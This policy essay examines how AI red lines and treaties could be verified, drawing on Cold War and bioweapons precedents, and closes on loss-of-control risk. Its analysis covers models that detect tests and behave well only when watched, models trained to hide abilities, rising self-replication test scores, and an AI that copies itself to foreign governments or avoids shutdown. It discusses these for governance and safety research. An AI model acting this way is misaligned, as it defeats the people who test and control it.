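The campaign sorts its examples into bans on uses and bans on behaviors. An inspector would also benefit from separating out bans on capabilities and bans on activities, because the evidence of a breach would differ.

| What the ban covers | What counts as a breach | What evidence would show it | Who could see the evidence | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A use, such as AI launching nuclear weapons | An AI system makes the decision without real human control | Command software, procedures and training | The state's own military, and perhaps a spy | Possibly not before a launch |
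| A behavior, such as self-replication | A model copies itself without permission | Network records and copies on other computers | The developer, cloud companies and security researchers | After it happens |
| A capability, such as expert help with bioweapons | A model could give a novice enough help to matter | Tests by people who know the field | The developer and any testers it admits | Before release if the tests work, otherwise after someone misuses it |
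| An activity, such as autonomous AI research | AI systems do more of the research than the agreement allows | Staff accounts, internal records and use of chips | The developer's employees and inspectors with access | While it is under way |

The ban on AI launching nuclear weapons depends on how human control is defined. If an officer has three minutes to approve a strike that an AI system recommends, a human is formally in control but may do little more than press the button. Mennesson and Harjani count this definition among the questions that governments still have to settle. Even with an agreed definition, outsiders could not check compliance, because nuclear powers disclose very little about their command systems. However, most leaders have their own reason to obey the ban, since they don't want a machine to start a war for them. The most likely exception is a state that expects an enemy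 to kill its leaders first, which was the fear behind the Soviet Dead Hand.

Self-replication leaves better evidence, because a model that copies itself to another server leaves a large file there. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, says self-replication is also easier to define than "power-seeking". An AI that acquires more computing power, for example, may just be doing its job well. But a ban is of little use if inspectors can enforce it only after a model has escaped, so the essay would make developers prove in advance that their systems will not cross the line. It concedes that "probably they cannot" do so for many current language models.

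The essay compares this requirement to nuclear power, where an operator must show that an accident is extremely unlikely before starting a reactor. Testing alone could not provide that kind of proof for AI. To be 95% confident that a model misbehaves less than once in a million uses, testers would need about 3 million trials that resemble real use, with no failures. Nuclear engineers calculate the risk of an accident largely from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. They can do this because they know how a reactor works, but nobody understands how a large AI model works nearly that well.

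The campaign's organizers now put the most stress on the red line against autonomous research. In September 2026 they joined other groups in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement (AI improving itself) until it is safe. The statement criticizes the current practice of companies setting, measuring and judging their own limits, and calls for a common threshold verified by independent experts. That threshold is difficult to define for the same reasons that an intelligence recursion makes a poor trigger for sabotage. AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether such red lines would work. One said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger behind it.

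### What capability tests can show

A model can have an ability that nobody has seen it use. If a tester gets a model to break into a secure network, the model has that ability. If the tester fails, the reason may be a badly worded request, missing tools or too little time.

Repeated failures in testing also don't prove that a model lacks a capability. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network on all 12 attempts. If it had failed all 12, the institute could not have ruled out a success rate as high as 22%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even 300 failures would not have ruled out a rate of about 1%. At that rate, a hacker who ran the model 1,000 times would almost certainly get in. This is a bigger problem for hacking than for biology, because a hacker knows right away whether an attempt has worked, while someone following an AI's advice on growing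 a pathogen may need weeks in a laboratory to find out.

Sometimes even the developer cannot tell whether a model has crossed a red line. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a small trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold, so it adopted stricter safeguards as a precaution. A government accused of breaking a treaty on the same evidence would surely dispute it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that most existing thresholds are qualitative or based on capabilities, which leaves room for such disputes.

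A model may also behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had remarked on being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from one set of automated tests, and a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. Suppose a model would misbehave in 5% of real situations, but recognizes nine tests out of ten and behaves well in those. Inspectors who ran 200 tests would have a 37% chance of seeing no misbehavior. If the model never recognized a test, that chance would be less than 1 in 20,000.

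Inspectors have some ways to uncover abilities that a model hides. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the user gave a password, and found that a little further training on good examples was often enough to bring it out. But inspectors would need to retrain the model themselves, and few governments or companies would give a rival's inspectors that much access. The method also works best with good examples of the forbidden skill, which for bioweapons would themselves be dangerous.

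A clean result can also go out of date, because the owner can train the model further, connect it to new tools or let it work for longer on each problem. If the owner has published the weights, anyone can remove the safeguards, a risk the signatories of the Paris Declaration acknowledge.

New models can improve quickly too. The AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that success rates on its simplified self-replication tasks had risen from 5% to 60% in two years, though it doubted that models could manage the whole process in the real world. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into the institute's hardest network, but two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in on every run they finished. If a treaty had forbidden companies to develop a model that could do this, OpenAI might have violated the treaty before anyone knew. Nuclear treaties hardly have to deal with this problem,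 because nobody builds a nuclear weapon by accident. An AI treaty would need to specify what a company must do when it discovers that it has crossed the line, such as stop using the model and report it. The treaty could also set a lower warning threshold that would trigger outside testing.

### Banning something easier to see

Arms-control negotiators have often limited something they could observe in place of something they could not. The first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers because satellites could count silos and submarines but not warheads. Both countries then put several warheads on each missile, so their arsenals kept growing while they obeyed the agreement.

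MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, is of this type because it limits training compute instead of capability. It would put nearly all AI chips in declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor their use or confirm that they were powered off. Better training methods could have the same effect as the extra warheads, so the draft also restricts research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests preventing the spread of AI systems that could automate the forbidden research, which would make such restrictions easier to verify. The closest precedent it finds is from 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls, added hacking software to its control list.

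Another option is to regulate what developers do. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. An inspector can establish that a company ran the agreed tests, let independent experts repeat them and held back the model when it failed, even though the inspector may not be able to establish that the model cannot help build a bioweapon. But a company could follow every step and still release a dangerous model if the tests were poor, and nobody can audit the testing of a model that a company or government has kept secret.

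### What arms-control specialists say

Arms-control specialists have published little about capability red lines. Ahmet Üzümcü, an experienced official, supported the idea by signing the Global Call, but his statement on the campaign's website is about the need to act and does not explain how inspectors would detect a breach. Most of the other comments concern nuclear command. In July 2026, Daryl Kimball, executive director of the Arms Control Association, warned in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that AI in nuclear operations could lead to miscalculation and the loss of effective human control. His warning is about a use of AI and would apply even if nobody built superintelligence.

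*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms-control verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. AI has no comparable way to detect a harmful outcome in advance, and research into the inner workings of models is not yet good enough to provide one. Better science could reduce this difference between AI and nuclear weapons. The campaign is more open to criticism for a gap in expertise, because it asks for "clear and verifiable" red lines but leaves both the definitions and the means of verification to later talks. Negotiators who want a verifiable treaty usually have to work out what they can observe before they decide what to ban.

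### What the biological and chemical treaties show

The campaign cites the Biological Weapons Convention as proof that enemies can agree on binding rules. The convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositary governments, yet it secretly expanded its weapons program after signing. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments got a detailed account of the program only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the program in 1992.

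This history also suggests caution about relying on whistleblowers. The earlier calculation assumed that each person on a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it within a year. At that rate, the Soviet program, which employed about 30,000 people at its height, would have produced around 300 reports a year. In a closed society, the real rate can evidently be close to zero.

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 have overseen the destruction of all the stockpiles that members declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. Inspection works better for chemical weapons than for biological ones largely because of the quantities involved. A militarily useful stock of nerve agent weighs tonnes, whereas a laboratory can destroy its bacteria before an inspection and grow more from a single vial. In 2001, the United States rejected a plan for biological inspections because it thought they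 would miss cheaters and expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefense laboratories.

AI resembles both technologies at different stages. Training the most capable models takes thousands of chips in large buildings, which are about as hard to hide as a chemical stockpile. The finished model is more like the vial, because the owner can hide it on a few disks and make more copies later.

Negotiators could still borrow from the wording of the chemical treaty, which bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon and separately lists specific chemicals for inspectors to monitor. The Soviet nerve agents known as Novichok fell under the general ban from the start, but members added them to the list only in 2019, after an attack with one in England. An AI treaty could combine a broad ban on helping people make weapons of mass destruction with a list of tests that experts update. But the Novichok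 case shows that such lists can lag by decades, which would be far too slow for AI. In a March 2026 report, the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons began listing ways people could misuse AI to make chemical weapons, and the campaign suggests basing red lines on this kind of work.

### Are unverified bans worth having?

Supporters of red lines can reply that a ban may change behavior even if nobody can verify it, and the biological weapons treaty offers some support for this. No government today openly says it has or wants such weapons, and even the Soviet Union hid its program instead of defending it. The treaty also requires members to outlaw biological weapons at home. The United States made it a crime to develop or possess them in 1990, which lets prosecutors act against a terrorist or a rogue scientist without international inspectors.

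However, it is hard to know how much of this restraint the treaty produced. President Nixon ended the American offensive program in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because the United States had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for germs that could spread unpredictably. Giving up a weapon of doubtful value is easier than giving up autonomous AI research, which could bring enormous profits and perhaps a decisive lead. The Soviet program also shows that an unverified ban can put the countries that obey it at a disadvantage for years without their knowledge.

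The damage a single violation could do also matters. The world survived the Soviet program, although it might not have if the weapons had been used in a war. If one uncontrolled superintelligence would be enough to cause a catastrophe, a ban that only most countries respected would not prevent it. A norm against helping with bioweapons is more useful, because each company that blocks such requests leaves terrorists with fewer sources of help. The norm also costs AI companies little, since none of them makes much money from helping terrorists.

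Domestic law can help more with AI than it could in the Soviet case, because private companies build most advanced models and a national regulator can demand access that no foreign inspector would get. Few countries' laws are ready for this yet. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that the laws in these jurisdictions do not match the international debate on red lines, which focuses on requiring developers to show, before release, that a model lacks a dangerous capability. The laws of the United States and China would matter most, because the leading companies are there. Even good laws there would mainly restrain companies, and a government that wanted a forbidden capability could exempt its own laboratories.

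## Small agreements first, or a comprehensive treaty?

Governments have made only modest promises to one another about AI. Many arms-control practitioners think small agreements should come first, because rivals who distrust each other rarely accept large restrictions all at once. Advocates of a treaty on superintelligence reply that the Cold War's small steps took decades, and that governments may have only a few years to act on AI.

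### Hotlines, notifications and rules of the road

A confidence-building measure lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting anyone's weapons. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre adapted several Cold War examples to military AI in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). One of their models is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which regulated dangerous maneuvers by American and Soviet ships and had the two navies meet regularly to discuss complaints.

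A modern version would set rules for how drones and robot ships behave near another country's forces. Other countries could check compliance by watching the vehicles, without reading their software. Some rules might be self-enforcing. If every country announced that its autonomous ships would fire only when fired upon, each would have a reason not to shoot first. Horowitz and Scharre also suggest marking autonomous vehicles, keeping them out of some disputed areas, agreeing on standards for testing military AI, and promising that humans will make every decision to launch nuclear weapons.

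Private companies build most advanced AI, so they would have to take part in some measures. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of a workshop held by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. The participants wanted governments to set up hotlines with each other, and companies to share information about incidents, publish their models' abilities and risks, label AI-generated content, and look for dangerous flaws together. They thought companies could share safety research without revealing how to make models more capable.

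The Cold War offers a precedent for sharing safety technology with an enemy. As Rendall and colleagues note, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, locks that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. An accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. But such help can be risky because, as Horowitz and Scharre warn, a country that learns to test its military AI better may end up with more effective weapons.

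Most of these measures are meant to prevent accidents and misunderstandings, not to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Markings on a drone might prevent a skirmish, but they would not help anyone find a forbidden training run. For people who want to halt the AI race, the value of these measures therefore depends largely on whether they lead to bigger agreements.

### Why small steps might grow

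Officials who meet regularly learn whom to call and what the other side means by its terms. They also develop procedures that a later treaty can use. Shoker and colleagues add that informal measures need fewer parties, risk less of a country's reputation and are easier to change as AI changes. *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability* suggests that psychology and organizational behavior will shape nuclear risk from AI more than the technology will, which would make regular contact between officials more important.

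Agreed rules are also useful when someone breaks them. Lawfare points out that lying about military intentions is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of them, and easier still when there are no rules that let others name and shame the offender.

Keeping a small agreement is also supposed to show good faith, but it shows very little when the agreement is easy to keep. Suppose one government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival would honor a major AI treaty. Suppose also that a rival that would honor the treaty has a 95% chance of keeping a small agreement, while one that would cheat on the treaty has a 90% chance, because it gives up almost nothing by keeping the small one. The government's confidence that its rival would honor the treaty rises to only 51% after the rival keeps one such agreement, and to 57% after it keeps five.

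Keeping a more demanding agreement is better evidence that a rival can be trusted with later ones. If a rival that would cheat later had only a 40% chance of keeping the first agreement, seeing it kept would raise a government's confidence in the rival from 50% to about 70%. The easiest measures to agree on are therefore usually the least informative, though they may still be worth having for the contacts and procedures they create.

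### What happened in the Cold War

| Date | Step | What it did | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Baruch Plan | Proposed international control of atomic energy, but failed | Everything |
| June 1963 | Hotline | Linked Washington and Moscow, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis | Any limit on weapons |
| August 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | Banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space | Underground tests |
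| 1968 | NPT | Committed most countries to staying without nuclear weapons | Any cap on the existing arsenals |
| May 1972 | SALT I and the Incidents at Sea Agreement | Limited missile launchers and missile defenses, and set rules for the two navies | The number of warheads on each missile |
| 1975 | Helsinki Final Act | Required advance notice of large military exercises in Europe | Compulsory inspections |
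| 1987 | INF Treaty | Eliminated about 2,700 American and Soviet missiles, with intrusive inspections | Long-range missiles |

Practitioners can point to nuclear history as a reason to start with small agreements. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put all dangerous atomic activity under an international authority and removed the veto over punishing violators. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first. Forty years later, after many smaller agreements, the two countries let each other's inspectors into their missile bases. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that it may be too early for AI arms control and recommends confidence-building measures in the meantime.

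The smaller agreements were also useful in themselves. During the Six-Day War in 1967, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to help a damaged US ship, not to join the fighting. In a 1985 article, the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the Incidents at Sea Agreement "a quiet success for arms control."

Supporters of a comprehensive treaty can point to the dangers that remained while the nuclear powers negotiated smaller agreements. The world's nuclear stockpile grew from roughly 33,000 warheads in 1963 to more than 60,000 in 1986. The United States put its forces on heightened alert during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, and in 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American missile attack. A gradual approach may be tolerable if the world survives the near-disasters along the way, but a single uncontrolled superintelligence might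 leave no chance to correct the mistake.

Small agreements can also replace larger ones. The 1963 test ban ended most of the radioactive fallout that had alarmed the public, and with it much of the pressure to stop testing altogether. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out more tests after the ban than before it. Diplomats did not finish a comprehensive test ban until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

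The best evidence that small agreements led to larger ones comes from Europe. The 1975 Helsinki rules on notifying other states of military exercises led to a stronger agreement in Stockholm in 1986, under which the Soviet Union accepted compulsory on-site inspections of exercises. The INF Treaty followed fifteen months later. However, Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985, and his wish to end the confrontation could explain both the Stockholm agreement and the INF Treaty. Twenty years of hotlines and treaties had not prevented the INF talks from collapsing in 1983, when the Soviet delegation walked out.

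The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement have outlasted both treaties. Small measures may last because they require little of each side. Their durability makes them useful in a crisis, but it does not show that they lead to disarmament.

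### Three more ambitious plans

MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would put an executive council in charge, whose only initial members would be the United States and China. A technical body could update definitions and methods, subject to the council's veto. Other members could suggest amendments, but the council would decide on them. This would make the treaty quicker to revise and give the two strongest countries a reason to join, though smaller countries might see it as another treaty, like the NPT, written to benefit the powerful.

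The treaty would also set shorter deadlines than most. A country accused of breaking it would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for a similar explanation.

MIRI's treaty would be much harder to leave than the NPT, which requires three months' notice. A departing country would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues have in mind North Korea, which left the NPT and built a bomb. Their rule would make departure much less dangerous if the country obeyed it, but a government determined to build superintelligence would have little reason to hand over its chips. If it refused, the other members would have to rely on sanctions or force.

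The philosopher William MacAskill proposes a less restrictive approach in *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, a research note published by Forethought in January 2026. The United States would promise to pause frontier AI development for one month when a panel of experts judged that an intelligence explosion was beginning. During that month it would host a convention to draft treaties on AI development, new weapons, space resources, the protection of democracy and the rights of digital beings. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too, although the United States would probably have the final say.

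MacAskill wants to act late because the danger would be clearer by then and AI could help with the negotiations. He thinks a one-month pause is politically realistic, since the United States would still be ahead afterward if its lead was much longer than a month. He concedes the plan would fail if the intelligence explosion took only days or weeks, unless countries had agreed beforehand to pause automatically. He calls the note a work in progress and does not currently plan to develop it further.

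A month is very short for drafting treaties. American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the partial test ban in less than two weeks in July 1963, but they had been discussing test bans since 1958. MacAskill expects much of the work to happen before the convention, as it often does with national constitutions. If he is right, governments would first need years of technical talks and draft texts, and those talks would be a kind of confidence-building.

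The third plan, "Plan A", comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it enough for the world to prepare.

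*Total research transparency would be nice*, from Planned Obsolescence, describes Plan A, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo's team, as basically an arms control deal. The United States and China would jointly regulate frontier AI so that each could work on safety without worrying that the other was cutting corners. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, summarize the deal as a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions. Even with this slowdown, change would be very fast by ordinary standards, and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

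In the scenario that Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes, the American government changes course in the late 2020s after several alarming events convince it that the situation is spiraling out of control and that China would continue its research if the United States slowed down alone. The Cuban missile crisis had a somewhat similar effect, as the hotline and the test ban both followed within a year. But a shock can also speed up a race. After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead.

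### Is there time for small steps?

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, 24 years before they signed the INF Treaty. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, as in the AI Futures Project's scenario, governments that began with the 2024 US-China statement on nuclear weapons would have about six years, a quarter of that time, to reach a comparable treaty.

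Scher and colleagues argue that waiting also makes a treaty harder to enforce. More chips will spread around the world, and governments may build secret data centers once they understand what is at stake. Better training methods keep reducing the number of chips a violator would need, sometimes abruptly. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress.

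MIRI also wants development to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model, because after that inspectors would have to control how people ran the model as well as how companies trained new ones. Its plan differs from MacAskill's mainly in timing. MacAskill would wait for clear signs of an intelligence explosion, while MIRI would act before they appear because it does not trust anyone to recognize the last safe moment.

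Another reason for haste is that partial success may not be enough. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* acknowledges that the NPT slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without stopping it. But it compares the danger of even one superintelligence built outside its proposed treaty to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange, and by that standard an AI treaty that only matched the NPT's record would fail.

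Small steps may be too slow, as these arguments show, but a comprehensive treaty might not be faster. Nobody has negotiated anything like MIRI's treaty, and Scher and colleagues accept that neither Washington nor Beijing is worried enough to sign it. If AI progress is slower than they expect, an early push for a complete halt could use up goodwill that governments need for more modest agreements. The disagreement is mostly about forecasts, so knowledge of the Cold War cannot settle it.

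The two approaches overlap. The draft treaty's appendices describe a route to the treaty that starts with small steps, which Scher and colleagues present as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Next they would set up secure channels, tell each other about large training runs in advance, and exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems. They would then test ways of verifying how chips are used before adopting the full treaty.

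Arms-control practitioners would recognize most of these measures, but Scher and colleagues choose them partly to prepare for a later halt. A hotline can help in many kinds of crisis, but a joint trial of chip monitoring would also show both countries whether a treaty could work.

### What governments have agreed by late 2026

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly committed to keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. China and the United States held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz and Scharre had recommended such a commitment almost four years earlier.

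The Lima statement was a real step, but it required little of either country. It did not define human control or provide a way to check it. Horowitz and Scharre had pointed out that most states would sign such a promise only if it already matched their practice, so they would lose little if a rival cheated. For the same reason, compliance is weak evidence of whether either country would accept limits on AI that required sacrifices.

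The later agreements are broader but not binding. In November 2026, The Next Web reported that neither the United States nor China had signed that month's Paris declaration, also known as the Paris Call. The Cold War agreements that Britain and the United States made with Moscow did include the countries whose weapons the signatories feared most.

Also in November, governments at the UN talks in Geneva gave experts two years to draw up rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The governments left open whether the rules would be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's report *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. The UN Secretary-General's call for a framework on AI risks within a year is only a request.

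The talks on autonomous weapons are a discouraging precedent for the pace of small steps, because 13 years of them produced only a decision to start drafting. However, those talks include many countries and usually proceed by consensus, so a single objection can hold them up. The United States and China could move much faster by themselves, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1963.

### What Chinese specialists have written

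Some Chinese specialists have supported confidence-building on AI for years. In a February 2020 article, Zhou Bo, then a senior colonel in the Chinese army, argued for measures between the United States and China covering military AI, citing the Incidents at Sea Agreement as an example. Horowitz and Scharre took the article as a sign that at least part of the Chinese military might cooperate.

Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general, co-wrote an article in *Noema* that December. It drew on unofficial talks between Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, in which experts discussed whether some targets should be off-limits to AI-enabled weapons. The two institutions later produced a shared glossary of AI terms. Shared definitions matter because negotiators who disagree about what "autonomous" means can sign the same agreement while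 committing to different things.

In a 2021 position paper on military AI, the Chinese government called for human control of weapons and urged countries not to use AI to pursue absolute military advantage. These are principles for how countries should behave, whereas Americans more often propose that countries share information about what they have.

The Chinese arms-control scholar Wu Riqiang argued in a 2013 article, *Certainty of Uncertainty*, that China's small nuclear force deterred partly because an attacker could not be sure of finding all of it. Secrecy can protect a weaker country. If Chinese leaders think about AI in the same way, they may welcome a promise not to attack power grids but refuse to exchange the locations of data centers. China could therefore resist the second stage of MIRI's plan.

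American officials have also said that their Chinese counterparts compare crisis hotlines to seat belts that encourage a reckless driver. Beijing objects to US patrols near its coast, and may see rules that make those patrols safer as permission to continue them. China suspended several military channels in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A hotline for AI emergencies would be useless if one side chose not to answer.

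Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to win a race to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who argues that this idea was created and promoted almost entirely by people linked to the United States. They suggest bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety as an early step. If they are right about China, modest cooperation now could help keep a race from starting, which is easier than stopping one.

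### How to tell whether small steps work

Good evidence that small agreements lead to larger ones would be an early agreement that supplied something the later one needed, such as trained inspectors, a tested procedure or a channel that negotiators used to settle a dispute. The Stockholm inspections come closest, since they gave the Soviet military practice at admitting foreign inspectors before the INF Treaty required much more of it. The order of signing alone would not prove that one agreement caused the other, because countries ready for a major treaty are usually ready for a hotline too.

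Small agreements do not always lead to larger ones. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and have exchanged lists of those facilities every year since 1992, even in periods of severe tension. But the agreement has not led to a treaty limiting either country's nuclear weapons. Mazarr recommends a similar promise not to attack AI projects.

China and India had agreements to prevent clashes on their disputed border, yet their soldiers fought there in 2020. Horowitz and Scharre think the agreements probably still saved lives, because both sides generally avoided using firearms. In 1998 and 2014, the United States and China signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air, but dangerous incidents continued. These cases suggest that confidence-building measures are better at limiting the damage from a rivalry than at ending it.

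The Lima statement on human control is an early test of whether small agreements on AI lead to larger ones. If they tend to, the United States and China should by now be working out what human control means or telling each other how they ensure it. Instead, neither supported the UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution on human control of nuclear command systems. One vote doesn't settle the matter, but it shows that agreeing to the principle one year did not commit either country to build on it the next.

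For a more demanding test, each country could notify the other before its largest training runs or let the other's experts try out monitoring equipment at a single data center. Either step would require more of a government than a declaration does, so compliance would be stronger evidence of good faith. A trial of the equipment would be useful even if it failed, because negotiators would learn which secrets the equipment exposed and what each government refused to show.

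## Loss of control and the assumption that states command their AI

Most of the criticism in this debate has come from nuclear specialists who think AI safety writers misunderstand deterrence. On loss of control, AI safety writers criticize the nuclear specialists. Deterrence theory explains how states influence one another, and the specialists who apply it to AI mostly assume that a state that builds superintelligence will be able to use it. If the AI might act against everyone's wishes, winning the race could be worse than never entering it.

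### What the strategists set aside

The clearest examples are in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. James Fearon works from a list of five national security problems that AGI might create. He thinks two of them, sudden "wonder weapons" and a shift in the global balance of power, are too unlikely to justify intense arms racing or preemptive attacks. He wants more attention to a third, amateurs who use AI to make weapons of mass destruction, and to some extent to a fourth, strategic instability. He has no considered view on the fifth, AI systems that threaten security on their own initiative. He worries about AI "escape", but by this he means that people might get unregulated access to AI and find malicious uses for it.

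Karl Mueller deals with loss of control in a footnote, where he sets aside the possibility that AI could take control of military forces on a large scale and start wars by itself. He considers this "unlikely and avoidable" in the near term. Loss of control is a broader danger, since an AI could do enormous harm without starting a war. The footnote is also hard to reconcile with his definition of AGI, which includes autonomous self-improvement, the ability that many AI safety researchers fear most.

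Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe also define AGI as highly autonomous, but they compare AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, which made other technologies more powerful. They want governments to stop treating AI as a "superweapon" and to ask how it changes existing weapons. An engine has no goals, so the comparison leaves out the possibility that AI might pursue its own.

These papers address narrower questions, and they can leave out loss of control without denying the danger. But the omission matters when their advice depends on it. Mueller, for example, thinks the United States should want other countries to welcome its lead in AI, or even an American monopoly on AGI. American reassurances might calm a government that feared American intentions, but they wouldn't calm one that feared that nobody could control the AI.

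Some strategists do include loss of control. Jim Mitre (2025) of RAND presented the five problems to a US Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony based on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd. Fearon's list comes from that paper, so he left out loss of control knowingly. In a talk that June, which the research company NSI summarized (2025), Mitre warned that progress on one of the five problems could make another worse. Racing to build wonder weapons first is an example, if it leaves less time to make the AI controllable.

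Mazarr expects some AI models to cause harm spontaneously, perhaps seriously enough to threaten the American homeland. He counts such events among the "discrete perils" that his strategy would address through resilience, better intelligence, and work on alignment and control. Those measures would help against a rogue AI that shut down a power grid for a week, but not much against one that prevented people from recovering. Mazarr does not explain why loss of control would stay limited. He probably assumes this because he expects gradual progress, which would give people time to learn from small failures before AI became powerful enough to cause a large one.

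### The case for a third danger

In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues argued that international relations scholars had concentrated overwhelmingly on AI with narrow functions. In a race to superintelligence, as in earlier arms races, a country may fall behind or the race may cause a war. The new danger is that the AI itself may end up in charge, and they call any analysis that ignores this possibility "drastically incomplete."

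Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to think that people could lose control of AI. Designers may specify the wrong objective. Even if they specify the right one, the AI may learn a different goal that produces the same good behavior in training, because training rewards what an AI does without revealing why it does it. Gaining resources and avoiding being switched off would also help an AI achieve almost any goal. Rendall and colleagues compare this to realist theories of international relations, in which states seek power because it helps them survive and achieve their other aims. Strategists who accept that reasoning about states have some reason to consider it for AI.

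Rivalry between states could make an uncontrolled AI harder to stop. Rendall and colleagues cite a scenario by Lukas Gloor in which an AI sends copies of its code to foreign governments and offers to help them dominate the world. A government losing the race would have the most reason to accept. Rendall and colleagues also describe a security dilemma between people and AI. If people fear that an AI will take over, and the AI expects them to shut it down, each may have a reason to strike first even though both would prefer to cooperate.

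Nuclear deterrence offers little help here. An AI with copies of itself in many countries would have no capital to bomb, and destroying the computers it used would also hurt the people who depended on them.

Fearon had asked how anyone could usefully define superintelligence if people cannot yet conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues answer that something hard to conceive of need not be improbable. Before modern medicine, for example, people would have struggled to imagine viruses, but biological warfare became a real danger.

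Their point is correct but does not quite answer Fearon, who was explaining why he would rather ask what superintelligence could not do than define it. A better objection is that none of the limits he identifies rules out loss of control. To deceive its operators or copy itself to another computer, an AI does not need to travel faster than light, predict a coin toss or foresee the outcome of a war.

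Fearon's main argument supports the case against racing. If nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence, the winner of the race would gain less, so there would be less reason to risk losing control to win.

### When racing stops paying

A simple model shows how much the risk changes the decision to race. Let V be what a state gains by building superintelligence first and keeping control of it. Let r be the chance that it loses control, and D the harm it would then suffer along with everyone else. If its rival would otherwise not build superintelligence, racing pays only when

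(1 − r)V > rD.

If D is ten times V, a state that races loses on average once r exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. If V is 100 and D is 1,000, a state that accepts a 5% risk gains 45 on average, while one that accepts a 10% risk loses 10. If D is 100 times V, the limit falls to about 1%.

D discourages racing much as nuclear retaliation discourages a first strike. But a state can avoid retaliation by not attacking, while a state that stays out of the AI race can still suffer a disaster caused by its rival. If waiting would not make a disaster less likely, D gives the state no reason to wait.

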